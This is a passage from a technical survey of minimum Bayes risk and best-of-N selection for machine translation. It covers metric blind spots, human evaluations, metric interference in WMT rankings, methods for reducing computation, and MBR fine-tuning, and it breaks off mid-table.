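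In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves a band in 1970. The translation selected with COMET gives the year as 1980, although most of the samples had the right year. In another selected translation, President Tebboune's name is misspelled "Tebboene". The problem was in COMET's scoring, which barely penalized a wrong digit or letter, so a candidate with such an error could be selected for its other qualities.

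Amrhein and Sennrich checked the apparent number errors by hand. About 4.4 percent of numbers were wrong with BLEU as the utility function and 4.6 percent with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The error rate was 7.2 percent with COMET's 2020 version and 16.6 percent with a 2021 version trained on professional error counts. Beam search translations matched the numbers in the source better than selections made with either COMET version did.

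They then measured COMET's sensitivity directly by making one small change to a human translation, keeping the same 100 pseudo-references, and recording how far the average utility fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun in the same ways by 0.232. They repeated the test on beam search outputs with two human translations as the references, in case the pseudo-references had caused these differences. All the decreases were larger, but changing a noun still lowered the utility about five times as much as changing a number.

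Retraining helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to COMET's 640,000 training examples, and gave the altered translations lower ratings. Using the metric retrained with the largest penalty produced fewer wrong numbers and names than before, but still more than beam search did. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers similarly, and that fine-tuning can't easily undo this.

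It is unclear whether newer metrics have solved the problem. MetricX-25's training data also included artificial errors, but the COMET experiment suggests that such examples may not be enough. The human evaluation described next used newer metrics and found many accuracy errors in the selected translations, but it did not count errors in numbers and names separately.

### What people thought of the selected translations

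Researchers had long known that a metric gives inflated scores to translations selected with it. Many therefore evaluated MBR selection with a different metric, assuming that this removed the bias. Kovacs and colleagues, at Google, tested the assumption with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from 2023. For each text in 14 language pairs, they drew 128 translations by epsilon sampling and selected among them with 12 reference-based metrics and 5 reference-free scorers. The table shows a few of the results, averaged over all language pairs.

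| Selected with | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
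| MetricX-QE (best-of-N) | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 17.6 |

Translations selected with a given metric scored best on that metric, but they also scored higher on most of the other trained metrics. Selection with MetricX raised XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points and CometKiwi23-XXL by 2.2, so using either as an independent check would have shown a clear improvement. Scores on the overlap metrics fell sharply. That alone doesn't settle whether the translations were better or worse, since translators in 2021 had preferred BLEURT's selections despite their low BLEU scores.

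Kovacs and colleagues therefore asked raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 texts in each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. The same person rated every translation of a given text, up to 15 of them, so strict and lenient raters affected all methods equally. Selection with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, whether by MBR or by best-of-N. In four cases it was significantly worse:

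- MBR with MetricX for Chinese–English
- Best-of-N with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam
- MBR with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, for English–Malayalam
- Best-of-N with AfriCOMET-QE, a scorer for African languages, for English–Swahili

In one Chinese text, a customer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and promises to send it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, if a little awkwardly. Selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL as the utility function produced a smoother sentence in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater penalised this with 10 points for accuracy.

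Both metrics also gave that sentence their best score against the human translation, so the choice can't be blamed only on the other samples. XCOMET-XXL scores were close to the maximum for all the translations shown, from 0.997 to 1.000, so a tiny difference decided the choice. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored the sentence below the greedy output.

Selection with a single metric tended to make translations into widely spoken languages more fluent, but accuracy got worse for most language pairs. For Chinese–English user reviews, selection with MetricX lowered the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per text but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. There were exceptions, such as English–German user reviews, where the accuracy penalty fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

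Kovacs and colleagues suggest that shared errors may be part of the cause. The version of MetricX they used did not read the source text, so a fluent invention that appears in many samples would get a high score. But their correlations suggest that the metrics themselves are the more likely cause. In five of the six language pairs, MetricX and COMET22 each agreed slightly better with the raters when using the 128 pseudo-references than when using the human reference. Agreement was weak in either case. For English–German, the rank correlation with the raters was at most 0.13 for both metrics.

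### Why earlier human evaluations favoured MBR

These results contradict the two human evaluations by Freitag and colleagues described earlier, in which selection with BLEURT led to fewer errors than beam search. Kovacs and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tomani and colleagues in which people preferred selected translations. They explain the difference mainly by improvements in the base models. In the older work, human translations were usually better than the models' ordinary outputs. In the new study, Gemini's greedy outputs had fewer errors than the human references in all six language pairs, and very few of Gemini's errors concerned fluency. If MBR's earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style, a fluent model has little to gain, while the metric's mistakes do as much harm as before.

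This fits the simple model above, where the real gain collapses as the candidates become more alike in quality. It remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not include an older, weaker translation model for comparison. The evaluations also differed in their metrics, and the newer study did not have people rate BLEURT's selections. Kovacs and colleagues checked how well BLEURT and other untested metrics agreed with the raters, and doubted that any would have done much better. But they could check this only on translations that had already been selected, not on all 128 candidates. They found no clear link between the type of text and the result, which is evidence against unfamiliar material being the main cause.

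Each translation had only one rater, and all the translations came from one model that is now several generations old. The study is still the strongest evidence against assuming that a gain on a second trained metric is real.

### Combining several metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, using several together should reduce the problem. The most successful method in the study ranks all 128 candidates with each metric and selects the one with the best average rank. A candidate that comes first on one metric and 61st on another has an average rank of 31, and loses to one that comes sixth and ninth. Using ranks also avoids having to reconcile the metrics' different scales.

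The best group contained all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, its reference-free version, COMET22 and BLEURT, as well as overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF. Across the six language pairs, raters found significantly fewer errors in its selections than in the greedy outputs. It was the best method overall and came first for every pair except English–Hindi. In both English–German and Chinese–English, its selections had slightly more errors than the greedy outputs for news, but fewer for each of the other five types of text.

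In the example of the unshipped order, this combination selected a sentence almost identical to the greedy output. The candidate that MetricX and XCOMET-XXL ranked highest was not selected because other metrics ranked it low.

How much a combination helps depends on how different the mistakes are. Suppose that k metrics have recurring errors of the same size, and that the correlation between any two metrics' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores then changes the variance of the error from σ_b² to

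σ_b² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With five metrics and a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to 36 percent of its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 84 percent, and adding more metrics of the same kind could never bring it below 80 percent. Trained metrics often learn from the same human ratings and use similar networks, so five of them may be little better than one. Adding an overlap metric can help even if it is worse on its own, because it makes different mistakes. MBR-BoN, described in the previous section, combines a reward model with a measure of agreement for a similar reason.

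### Metric interference in evaluation and training data

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* for any case in which the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's outputs and evaluates them. They measured both direct interference, where the metric selects the outputs, and indirect interference, where it influences the model's training.

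To study direct interference, they drew 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Selecting English–Chinese translations with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of that size would normally mean that people almost certainly prefer the new system, but BLEURT fell slightly, from 72.9 to 72.6, and chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

Pombal and colleagues traced the disagreement to selection by comparing individual translations. When they compared the ordinary outputs of the 7-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter version, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had become better or worse for more than 70 percent of the texts. When they compared the small model's outputs before and after selection with COMET, agreement fell to about 63 percent, and for about a third of the texts the COMET score rose while the chrF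 score fell. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, but less strongly. They found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores in another set of English–Chinese translations, so chrF's failure to credit good paraphrases does not fully explain the disagreement.

Language-model judges have the same weakness. When the smaller Prometheus 2 judge selected Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

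Indirect interference was milder. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by taking those that one of three reference-free scorers rated highest. Each scorer favoured the model trained on its own choices, and so did the reference-based metric from the same family. But almost all the metrics, including BLEU, gave higher scores to models trained on filtered data than to those trained on random data. With CometKiwi as the filter, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2 for English–Chinese. The metrics could therefore show that filtering helped, but not which filter was best. The translations already existed, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model learns from its own selected outputs. A later section describes a case in which such training led to repetition.

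Their remedy, MintAdjust, corrects the evaluation and leaves the selection as it is. It works in three steps:

1. Score translations that no metric helped to select, using COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For a system that used COMET to select its outputs, replace each COMET score with the predicted one.

The prediction is the COMET score that would normally go with such results on the other metrics, so it leaves out much of the gain that appears only in COMET scores. The method needs no human ratings, but selection with COMET also inflates related metrics, so the prediction is still somewhat inflated.

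Pombal and colleagues tested MintAdjust on a version of Tower-v2 that had used COMET for MBR selection in a 2024 translation competition. Metrics had ranked this system first in all 11 language pairs, but people had not. The test measured how well each method's comparisons between this system and its competitors matched human comparisons, with 1 being a perfect match. Uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278, so the correction made almost no difference. It helped a little in comparisons with the strongest competitors, raising the score from 0.678 to 0.685. The best of many variants scored 0.866 over all competitors. It used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems.

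The uncorrected results are more surprising because MetricX and XCOMET, which were not used in the selection, scored 0.822 and 0.820, slightly below COMET. Simply switching to another trained metric would not have helped in this test.

### Systems tuned to metrics in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a translation competition every year, and ranks the systems first with metrics and then with human annotators. In 2025, the metric ranking for most language pairs combined two reference-based metrics, a reference-free scorer and two language-model judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might still favour teams that had used MBR or best-of-N selection. The trained metrics correlate strongly with each other, and some teams had used one of the judging prompts as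 a training reward.

The human results justified the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. In the human ranking, it was statistically level with the best translations in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. For English–Japanese it scored 79.9 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, scored 85.8. The rankings probably differed because the model had been trained with reinforcement learning to score highly on XCOMET-XXL and with a language-model judge. It did not use MBR selection, but the metrics it had optimised were the same as those in the ranking or closely related to them. It was still strong for its size, and the best in 10 language pairs among open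 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

The largest discrepancy was for Egyptian Arabic, where the metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Many systems, including some that had not been tuned with a metric, wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Reference-free metrics usually have no information about which language the output should be in, so they are unlikely to penalize this mistake. A whole batch of samples can also easily share it.

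However, a system that uses MBR selection can still get good human ratings. Eleven teams reported using MBR selection, and one of them, Algharb, came first for English–Chinese in the human evaluation, although Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked well ahead of it on the metrics. Algharb also used fine-tuning, preference training and a reference-free scorer, so its success can't be credited to MBR alone.

Training on metrics can also produce gains that people notice. *Mending the Holes* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method designed to stop models from exploiting such metrics. Annotators preferred the trained model's English–Kannada translations to those of LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open translation model, in 51 percent of cases and rated the two equal in 39 percent. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, the figures were 42 and 34 percent. This human evaluation did not include a model trained without the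 safeguards, so it can't show how much they contributed.

Metrics may now have particular trouble with the best systems. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 English texts each for Chinese and Russian from the 2025 human evaluation, each translated by eight systems. They compared the human ranking of the eight translations with rankings by trained metrics that score each translation on its own. The best metric's rank correlation with the human ranking was only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 means no relationship. With correlations this low, the simple model predicts that most of a reported gain will be false.

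Newer language models did better when they compared the translations in pairs and chose the better one. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached correlations of 0.22 and 0.31. To cancel any preference for the translation shown first, the team ran every comparison in both orders and added up the wins and losses. Swapping the order changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's choice in 10 to 14 percent of cases, compared with about half for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like MBR selection, this method compares every candidate with every other, but it judges which is better rather than how well they match, so a candidate gets no credit for being typical. The test did not include MBR selection. It also used translations from different systems, which usually differ more than samples from a single model, so choosing among a single model's samples is probably even harder.

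## What the comparisons cost and how the cost is cut

Selecting with several metrics multiplies a cost that is already high with one. If generating a sample takes time G and one utility calculation takes time U, MBR selection with N samples takes roughly

N × G + N² × U

Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that scoring usually takes most of the time when the utility function is a neural network. Doubling the number of samples, N, doubles the generation time but quadruples the scoring time.

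With 128 samples, minimum Bayes risk selection computes 16,384 scores per input, while best-of-N computes 128. With 1,024 samples, it computes more than a million. In the experiments in Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, about 500 of Google's TPU chips took 5 hours per language pair to generate 1,024 translations of each text. About 2,000 older-generation chips then took 24 hours to compute all the pairwise MetricX scores.

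Making training data involves fewer candidates per prompt but many prompts. In each training round, Wu and colleagues generated 12 candidates for each of 3,000 prompts, for a total of 36,000 answers and 3,000 × 12² = 432,000 judge scores. The trained model then answers without selection, so this computation is needed only during training.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. Going from 128 to 32 cuts the scoring by a factor of 16 and the generation by a factor of 4. In the German–English experiments by Trabelsi and colleagues, this lowered the COMET score only from 79.97 to 79.91. Keeping all 128 candidates but comparing each with only 8 pseudo-references takes the same number of comparisons as using 32 samples, and gave a slightly lower COMET score of 79.87. A more complicated method is therefore worth using only if it beats a smaller sample that takes the same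 amount of computation.

### Metrics that encode each text once

Comparisons take less computation when the program can reuse work. COMET encodes each text separately, so the program can store the embeddings and run the large encoder only once per text. Only the small network that turns embeddings into a score runs N² times.

BLEURT and MetricX process the candidate and the reference together, so the whole network has to run for every pair. A language-model judge also has to run for every pair, and it usually writes an assessment before each score. If each of 12 answers has 300 tokens and each assessment has 100, generating the answers takes 3,600 tokens, while the 144 assessments take 14,400. The judge also has to read two answers for each assessment.

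*Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for COMET with 1,024 translations per sentence. Encoding the texts took 0.30 seconds, and running the small network on more than a million pairs took 0.32 seconds. Best-of-N selection with COMETKiwi took 0.45 seconds for only 1,024 scores, because COMETKiwi processes the source and the candidate together. But *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) reports 23 seconds for the same version of COMET and the same number of samples, so the hardware and the program can affect the time more than the choice of method does.

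### Dropping unlikely winners early

A few comparisons are often enough to show that a candidate won't win. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, use this to avoid precise estimates for weak candidates:

1. Compare all candidates with a small set of pseudo-references, such as 8, and find the current leader.
2. Draw 8 pseudo-references at random from these 8, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Recompute the averages from the utilities already available. Do this 500 times.
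3. Remove every candidate that matches or beats the leader in fewer than 1 percent of the draws.
4. Double the number of pseudo-references and repeat with the remaining candidates, until only one is left or the number of pseudo-references reaches 256.

The second step is a *bootstrap*, a standard way to estimate how much an average would vary from sample to sample. A candidate that trails the leader on all 8 pseudo-references loses in every resample and drops out immediately, while one that leads on several of them usually survives to the next round.

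For German–English translation with about 254 candidates, pruning reduced the number of COMET scores per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831, and the average score stayed at 78.37. With chrF++, it took 9,542 scores. Pruning selected the same translation as standard MBR in 85 percent of cases. Where the two differed, bilingual readers gave 125 ratings: 48 preferred standard MBR, 42 preferred the pruned version, and 35 were ties.

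The total time fell proportionally much less than the number of scores computed. For 100 sentences, computing utilities from the embeddings took 13 seconds instead of 193, but the total fell only from 398 to 211 seconds because generating the texts still took 96 seconds and encoding them took 100. Beam search took 27 seconds in total.

### Spending a fixed budget in rounds

Confidence-based pruning has several settings to tune, and users can't fix the number of scores in advance. Jinnai and Ariu's adaptive MBR, which approximates the standard MBR choice, needs only a budget for the number of scores. Because the MBR choice is a medoid, the method uses an existing algorithm for finding medoids, which divides the budget equally among rounds and removes the worse half of the candidates after each round.

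For example, with 64 samples and a budget of 768 scores, the program runs six rounds of 128 scores each. It first compares all 64 candidates with 2 pseudo-references and keeps the best 32. It then compares these with 4 pseudo-references and keeps 16. It continues halving the candidates and doubling the pseudo-references until it compares the last two candidates with all 64. Later rounds reuse many scores from earlier ones, so the program computes only 448 scores instead of the full 4,096.

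In translation experiments with 64 and 128 samples, adaptive MBR came close to the full method's COMET score with a quarter to an eighth of the utility calculations. It did about as well as confidence-based pruning, even though Jinnai and Ariu had used the test data to choose the best pruning settings for each budget. Results were similar for image captions. Drawing more samples did not help when the budget was small, because each candidate got too few comparisons.

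Users still have to choose the budget. Jinnai and Ariu mention a rule from the literature on medoids, but they did not test it. Under this rule, the user runs the algorithm, doubles the budget, runs it again, and stops if the winner is the same.

### Averaging the pseudo-references into one

Pruning reduces the number of comparisons, but for some utility functions a single comparison per candidate gives the same result as all of them. Suppose that a function f turns each text into a list of numbers, and that the utility is the inner product of two such lists, u(h, r) = f(h) · f(r). The candidate's part is then the same in every term of the average, so it can move outside the sum:

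(1/M) × [f(h) · f(r₁) + … + f(h) · f(r_M)] = f(h) · { (1/M) × [f(r₁) + … + f(r_M)] }

The expression in braces is the average of the pseudo-references. It doesn't depend on h, so the program computes it once and compares each candidate with it. With N candidates and M pseudo-references, this takes N comparisons instead of N × M, and the result is exact.

Majority voting is an example in which f(h) is a list with a 1 for the output's final answer and a 0 for every other answer. The average of these lists contains each answer's share of the votes, and the inner product gives the share for the candidate's answer. Voting therefore only requires counting answers, without comparing pairs of outputs.

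For other utility functions, the score against the average generally differs from the average of the scores. If a text were a single number r and s(r) the utility of a fixed candidate, then

average of s(r) ≈ s(average of r) + ½ × s″ × variance of r

where s″ is the curvature of s at the average. The error is small if s is nearly a straight line or the pseudo-references are close together. It affects the choice only if it differs between candidates.

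Comparing candidates with the average of the pseudo-references, instead of with each one, can change the choice when there are outliers. Suppose that texts are points on a line and that utility falls with distance. Four pseudo-references are at 0 and one is at 10, so their average is at 2. The average distance to the pseudo-references is 2 for a candidate at 0 and 3.2 for a candidate at 2, so standard MBR selects the first. If the candidates are compared only with the average, the second wins because it is exactly there.

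Vamvas and Sennrich tried this method, which they call *reference aggregation*, with chrF and COMET. For chrF, they averaged how often each character sequence occurs in the pseudo-references. For COMET, they averaged the pseudo-references' embeddings, which is an approximation because COMET uses the absolute difference between the candidate and reference embeddings and then applies a nonlinear network. The table shows averages over four translation directions with 1,024 samples per sentence. They measured quality with BLEURT, which they did not use for selection.

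| Method | BLEURT | Utility time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 73.17 | – | 0.2 |
| chrF, standard MBR | 73.44 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| chrF, one averaged reference | 73.41 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| COMET, standard MBR | 74.93 | 23.1 | 27.9 |
| COMET, one averaged reference | 74.67 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| COMET, averaged reference, then standard MBR on the top 20 | 74.87 | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Averaging the references cut the time spent computing the utility by 82 percent for chrF and by 95 to 99 percent for COMET, depending on the version. Quality hardly changed with chrF, but with COMET the BLEURT score fell by 0.26 points, about 15 percent of the gain over beam search. Using the averaged reference only to find the best 20 candidates, and then running standard MBR on those, recovered most of the loss. Generating the samples then took most of the remaining time.

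### Clustering the pseudo-references

A single average can misrepresent a sample that contains several distinct groups of texts. Deguchi and colleagues therefore sort the pseudo-references' embeddings into 64 clusters with *k-means*, which starts with 64 points that are far apart, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. They then score each candidate against the 64 cluster averages, or centroids.

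With 1,024 samples, clustering and scoring together took 57 milliseconds, compared with 322 milliseconds for scoring all pairs. The clustering method was therefore 5.7 times as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast when encoding time is included. Its average COMET score over six translation directions was 82.1, compared with 82.2 for standard MBR.

When the candidates came from nine different translation models, the centroids did slightly better than standard MBR, with a COMET score of 87.0 against 86.7. Deguchi and colleagues attribute this to the centroids being less affected by an uneven distribution of candidates. Each centroid has the same weight, so a cluster of three texts counts as much as a cluster of a hundred. The method therefore no longer estimates expected utility under the models' own distribution. Equal weighting can help when one group of similar outputs is large for a bad reason,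 but it also gives more influence to odd outputs. COMET was both the utility function and the measure of quality, so the 0.3-point gain is weak evidence about whether equal weighting helps.

### Completing a partly observed table of scores

Averaging and clustering both require a metric that encodes texts separately. For metrics that don't, such as MetricX, Trabelsi and colleagues set up a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, compute only some of the scores, and estimate the rest.

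In the simplest case, the table of scores has *rank* 1, meaning that each score is a number for the candidate multiplied by a number for the pseudo-reference. If candidate A scores 0.8 and candidate B scores 0.4 against one pseudo-reference, and A scores 0.6 against another, then B must score 0.3 against the second. In a table of rank k, each candidate and each pseudo-reference has k numbers, and each score is the sum of the k products.

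The program computes a random sixteenth of the scores and assigns arbitrary starting numbers to the pseudo-references. It finds the numbers for the candidates that best fit the known scores, then holds those fixed and improves the pseudo-references' numbers. After repeating these two steps 10 to 30 times, it fills in the missing scores from the fitted numbers and averages each row as usual.

Trabelsi and colleagues justify the method by measuring the tables' singular values, which show how much of a table each added rank explains. For 128 samples scored with MetricX, the first averaged 93.4 and the second 3.8. The large first value is weak evidence for the method, because a table with 0.73 in every cell would also have a first singular value of 93.4 but contain no information about which candidate is best.

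The translation results are better evidence. The table shows COMET scores for 128 samples, with MetricX as the utility function.

| Method | Scores computed | German–English | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MBR | 16,384 | 79.97 | 79.17 |
| Completed table | 1,024 | 80.01 | 79.23 |
| Standard MBR on 32 of the samples | 1,024 | 79.91 | 79.06 |
| 128 candidates, 8 pseudo-references | 1,024 | 79.87 | 78.99 |

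Completion matched standard MBR and beat the simpler methods, but by at most 0.24 points. Professional translators also checked 65 English–German texts on which all four methods disagreed, this time with 256 samples. The average error penalty was 1.17 for standard MBR, 1.37 for completion, 1.57 for the smaller sample and 1.75 for the reduced set of pseudo-references. This order is plausible, but 65 texts are too few to be sure of it.

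The method fails when too few scores are known. Natsumi, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement-Constrained Probabilistic Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied it to 1,024 English–German translations with BLEURT as the utility function. With 1 in 16 scores known, the selected translations matched standard MBR's XCOMET score of 67.8. With 1 in 512 known, the XCOMET score fell to 60.9, close to beam search's 59.6. At that rate, the program must estimate eight numbers per candidate from only two scores.

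Their remedy adds scores from a smaller version of BLEURT, trained to imitate the full one. The program completes a table for each version and penalises differences between the two sets of estimated scores. With about the same total computation, this raised the XCOMET score from 60.9 to as much as 63.4. With a sixteenth of the scores, there was little left to improve. The main comparison did not include the simplest alternative, which is to use about 2,000 scores to compare 45 samples with each other in full.

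### Filtering with a reference-free scorer first

A program can also remove weak candidates before comparing them. It rates all the candidates with a reference-free scorer, keeps the best few, and applies MBR selection to those. With 128 candidates and a shortlist of 20, this takes 128 ratings. If the 20 serve as their own pseudo-references, it also takes 400 utility scores, instead of 16,384 without the shortlist. Using all 128 samples as pseudo-references raises the number of utility scores to 2,560 but avoids estimating expected utility from a filtered sample.

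The filter can also be a utility function that is fast to compute, such as one based on word overlap. When Jinnai and Ariu tried this on summaries and image captions, it sometimes beat standard MBR on ROUGE or BLEU, probably because the filter acted as a second metric. Filtering can also give worse results than standard MBR, because MBR selection can't bring back a good candidate that the filter has removed.

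If the filter is a large model, rating only some of the candidates saves computation. Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, rate a few at random and predict the other ratings from the similarity between embeddings the translation model has already produced. They then rate the candidate with the highest expected improvement over the current best, which favours candidates that resemble good ones or whose predicted ratings are very uncertain. With 200 samples per sentence, 70 ratings chosen this way found translations with an average COMETKiwi score of 0.8210, compared with 0.8149 for 70 random ratings and a maximum possible score of 0.8216. Cheng and colleagues looked only for the best candidate, so the method may be less efficient at finding a shortlist.

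A language-model judge may be a poor filter because it often gives several candidates the same score. In an experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt had the same score 67 percent of the time, and candidates tied for the top score in 99 percent of cases. Which candidates made a shortlist of fixed length would then depend largely on chance, so keeping every candidate that ties at the cut-off is safer.

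### Savings with language-model judges

Averaging and clustering don't work with a judge, because a judge needs text to read and several answers can't be averaged into one text. Pruning, adaptive rounds, table completion and filtering only reduce the number of scores computed, so they would work with any utility function. But the experiments described here tested them with metrics, mostly on translation, and a judge's coarse, noisy scores make it harder to tell early which candidates can't win.

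Pruning also saves less when the batch of candidates is small. With 12 candidates, a first pruning round with 8 pseudo-references alone computes 96 of the 144 scores. Comparing each candidate with only 4 others would reduce a training round from 432,000 scores to 144,000, but random errors in the averages would be about 1.7 times as large.

Pruning and adaptive rounds are designed to find only the best candidate, which is another drawback when making preference pairs. A pair also needs a rejected output, and candidates that drop out early have only rough averages. Table completion estimates an average for every candidate, so it is better suited to choosing the worst one.

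Little of the newer work on efficiency is about MBR itself. In July 2026, Sakai and colleagues listed six papers on making MBR more efficient, and only the one by Natsumi and colleagues was later than 2024. More recent research on judges tries to reduce the number of comparisons of a different kind, in which the judge reads two answers and chooses the better one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament, which needs 11 matches for 12 candidates instead of the 66 needed to compare every pair once. The result depends on how the candidates are paired, and one wrong decision can eliminate the best answer.

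*BOSS* (2026) divides a fixed token budget between generating answers and comparing them. It groups the samples by final answer and uses the remaining tokens to compare answers that could still win, repeating each comparison in random order if the budget allows. If no tokens remain for comparisons, it returns the most common answer.

*Swiss* tournaments pair competitors with similar results so far in each round. They eliminate nobody, so they produce a full ranking. *HumorRank* (2026) used this format to rank nine language models by how funny their jokes were. The rankings by two different judges had a correlation of 0.89 with all 36 pairs per prompt, 0.86 with 12 pairs, and 0.81 with 8. These rankings combine results from many prompts, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Ranking the candidates for a single prompt would probably require a larger share of the pairs.

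## Fine-tuning on the selected output

*MBR fine-tuning* trains a model on the outputs chosen by MBR selection, so that it can answer new prompts without selection. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues at Google, 2023) introduced the method for translation. It also tested *QE fine-tuning*, which uses the outputs chosen by best-of-N selection instead.

### Learning from the model itself or from a teacher

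MBR fine-tuning has four steps:

1. Collect prompts. For translation these are sentences in the source language, and nobody has to translate them.
2. Sample many outputs per prompt from a teacher model, and find the one with the highest expected utility, ŷ.
3. Fine-tune a student model by minimising −log P_student(ŷ | x), the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning.
4. Use the student with greedy decoding or beam search.

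In *self-training*, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, but it can still learn because the utility function adds information. If the winner was one of 256 samples, the model could already produce it but rarely did. Training makes the winner more probable, along with word choices shared by winners for different prompts, which can improve answers to new prompts. With a stronger teacher, the student also trains on outputs that it would hardly ever have sampled. *Distillation*, the established technique of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, had usually used outputs from greedy decoding or beam search.

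### How minimum risk training differs

*Minimum risk training* is an older method that also uses expected loss. MBR selection keeps the model's probabilities fixed and looks for the best text. Minimum risk training keeps a human reference r fixed and changes the model's probabilities, so that its outputs match r better on average. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimised this sum for each training sentence:

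Σ_y Q(y | x) × Δ(y, r), with Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x)^α

Here y ranges over about 100 samples and the human translation, and the loss Δ is usually negative BLEU. The exponent α controls how strongly a translation's weight depends on its probability under the model. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.005, so a translation a million times as probable as another gets only 1.07 times the weight.

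In one example, three translations have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected loss of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the expected loss to −0.83.

The method raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points for Chinese–English, but by only 1.4 for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Two evaluators compared 100 Chinese–English translations and preferred the new model's about 54 percent of the time and the old model's about 23 percent. Finkelstein and colleagues describe the training as unstable and expensive and the gains as modest, which fits the French and German results better than the Chinese ones.

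Minimum risk training needs a human reference for every prompt, while MBR fine-tuning needs none. Minimum risk training also trains the model on all the samples, including the bad ones, and draws new samples as the model changes. MBR fine-tuning uses only the selected outputs, from a dataset made in advance. Finkelstein and colleagues note that one could combine the two methods by scoring the samples in minimum risk training with expected utility instead of against a human reference.

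The loss can also be a trained metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training with trained metrics as losses to study those metrics, since a model that optimises a metric directly is likely to produce outputs that the metric overrates.

### The original experiments

The student was an English–German translation model with 375 million parameters. Finkelstein and colleagues drew 256 candidates per sentence by epsilon sampling and used BLEURT as the utility function. For QE fine-tuning, they used a reference-free version of MetricX to choose among the same candidates.

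The first set of prompts had 30,426 sentences from past translation competitions, with human translations that allowed a direct comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The second set had 200,000 English sentences from the web, without translations. In some runs the teacher was PaLM-2 Bison, a much larger Google model. The table shows scores on Comet20, the 2020 version of COMET. The last column is for students that had already been trained on the 30,426 human translations.

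| Source of training outputs | Sentences | Starting from the base model | Starting after human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 57.79 | 60.95 |
| Own beam search | 30,426 | 57.08 | – |
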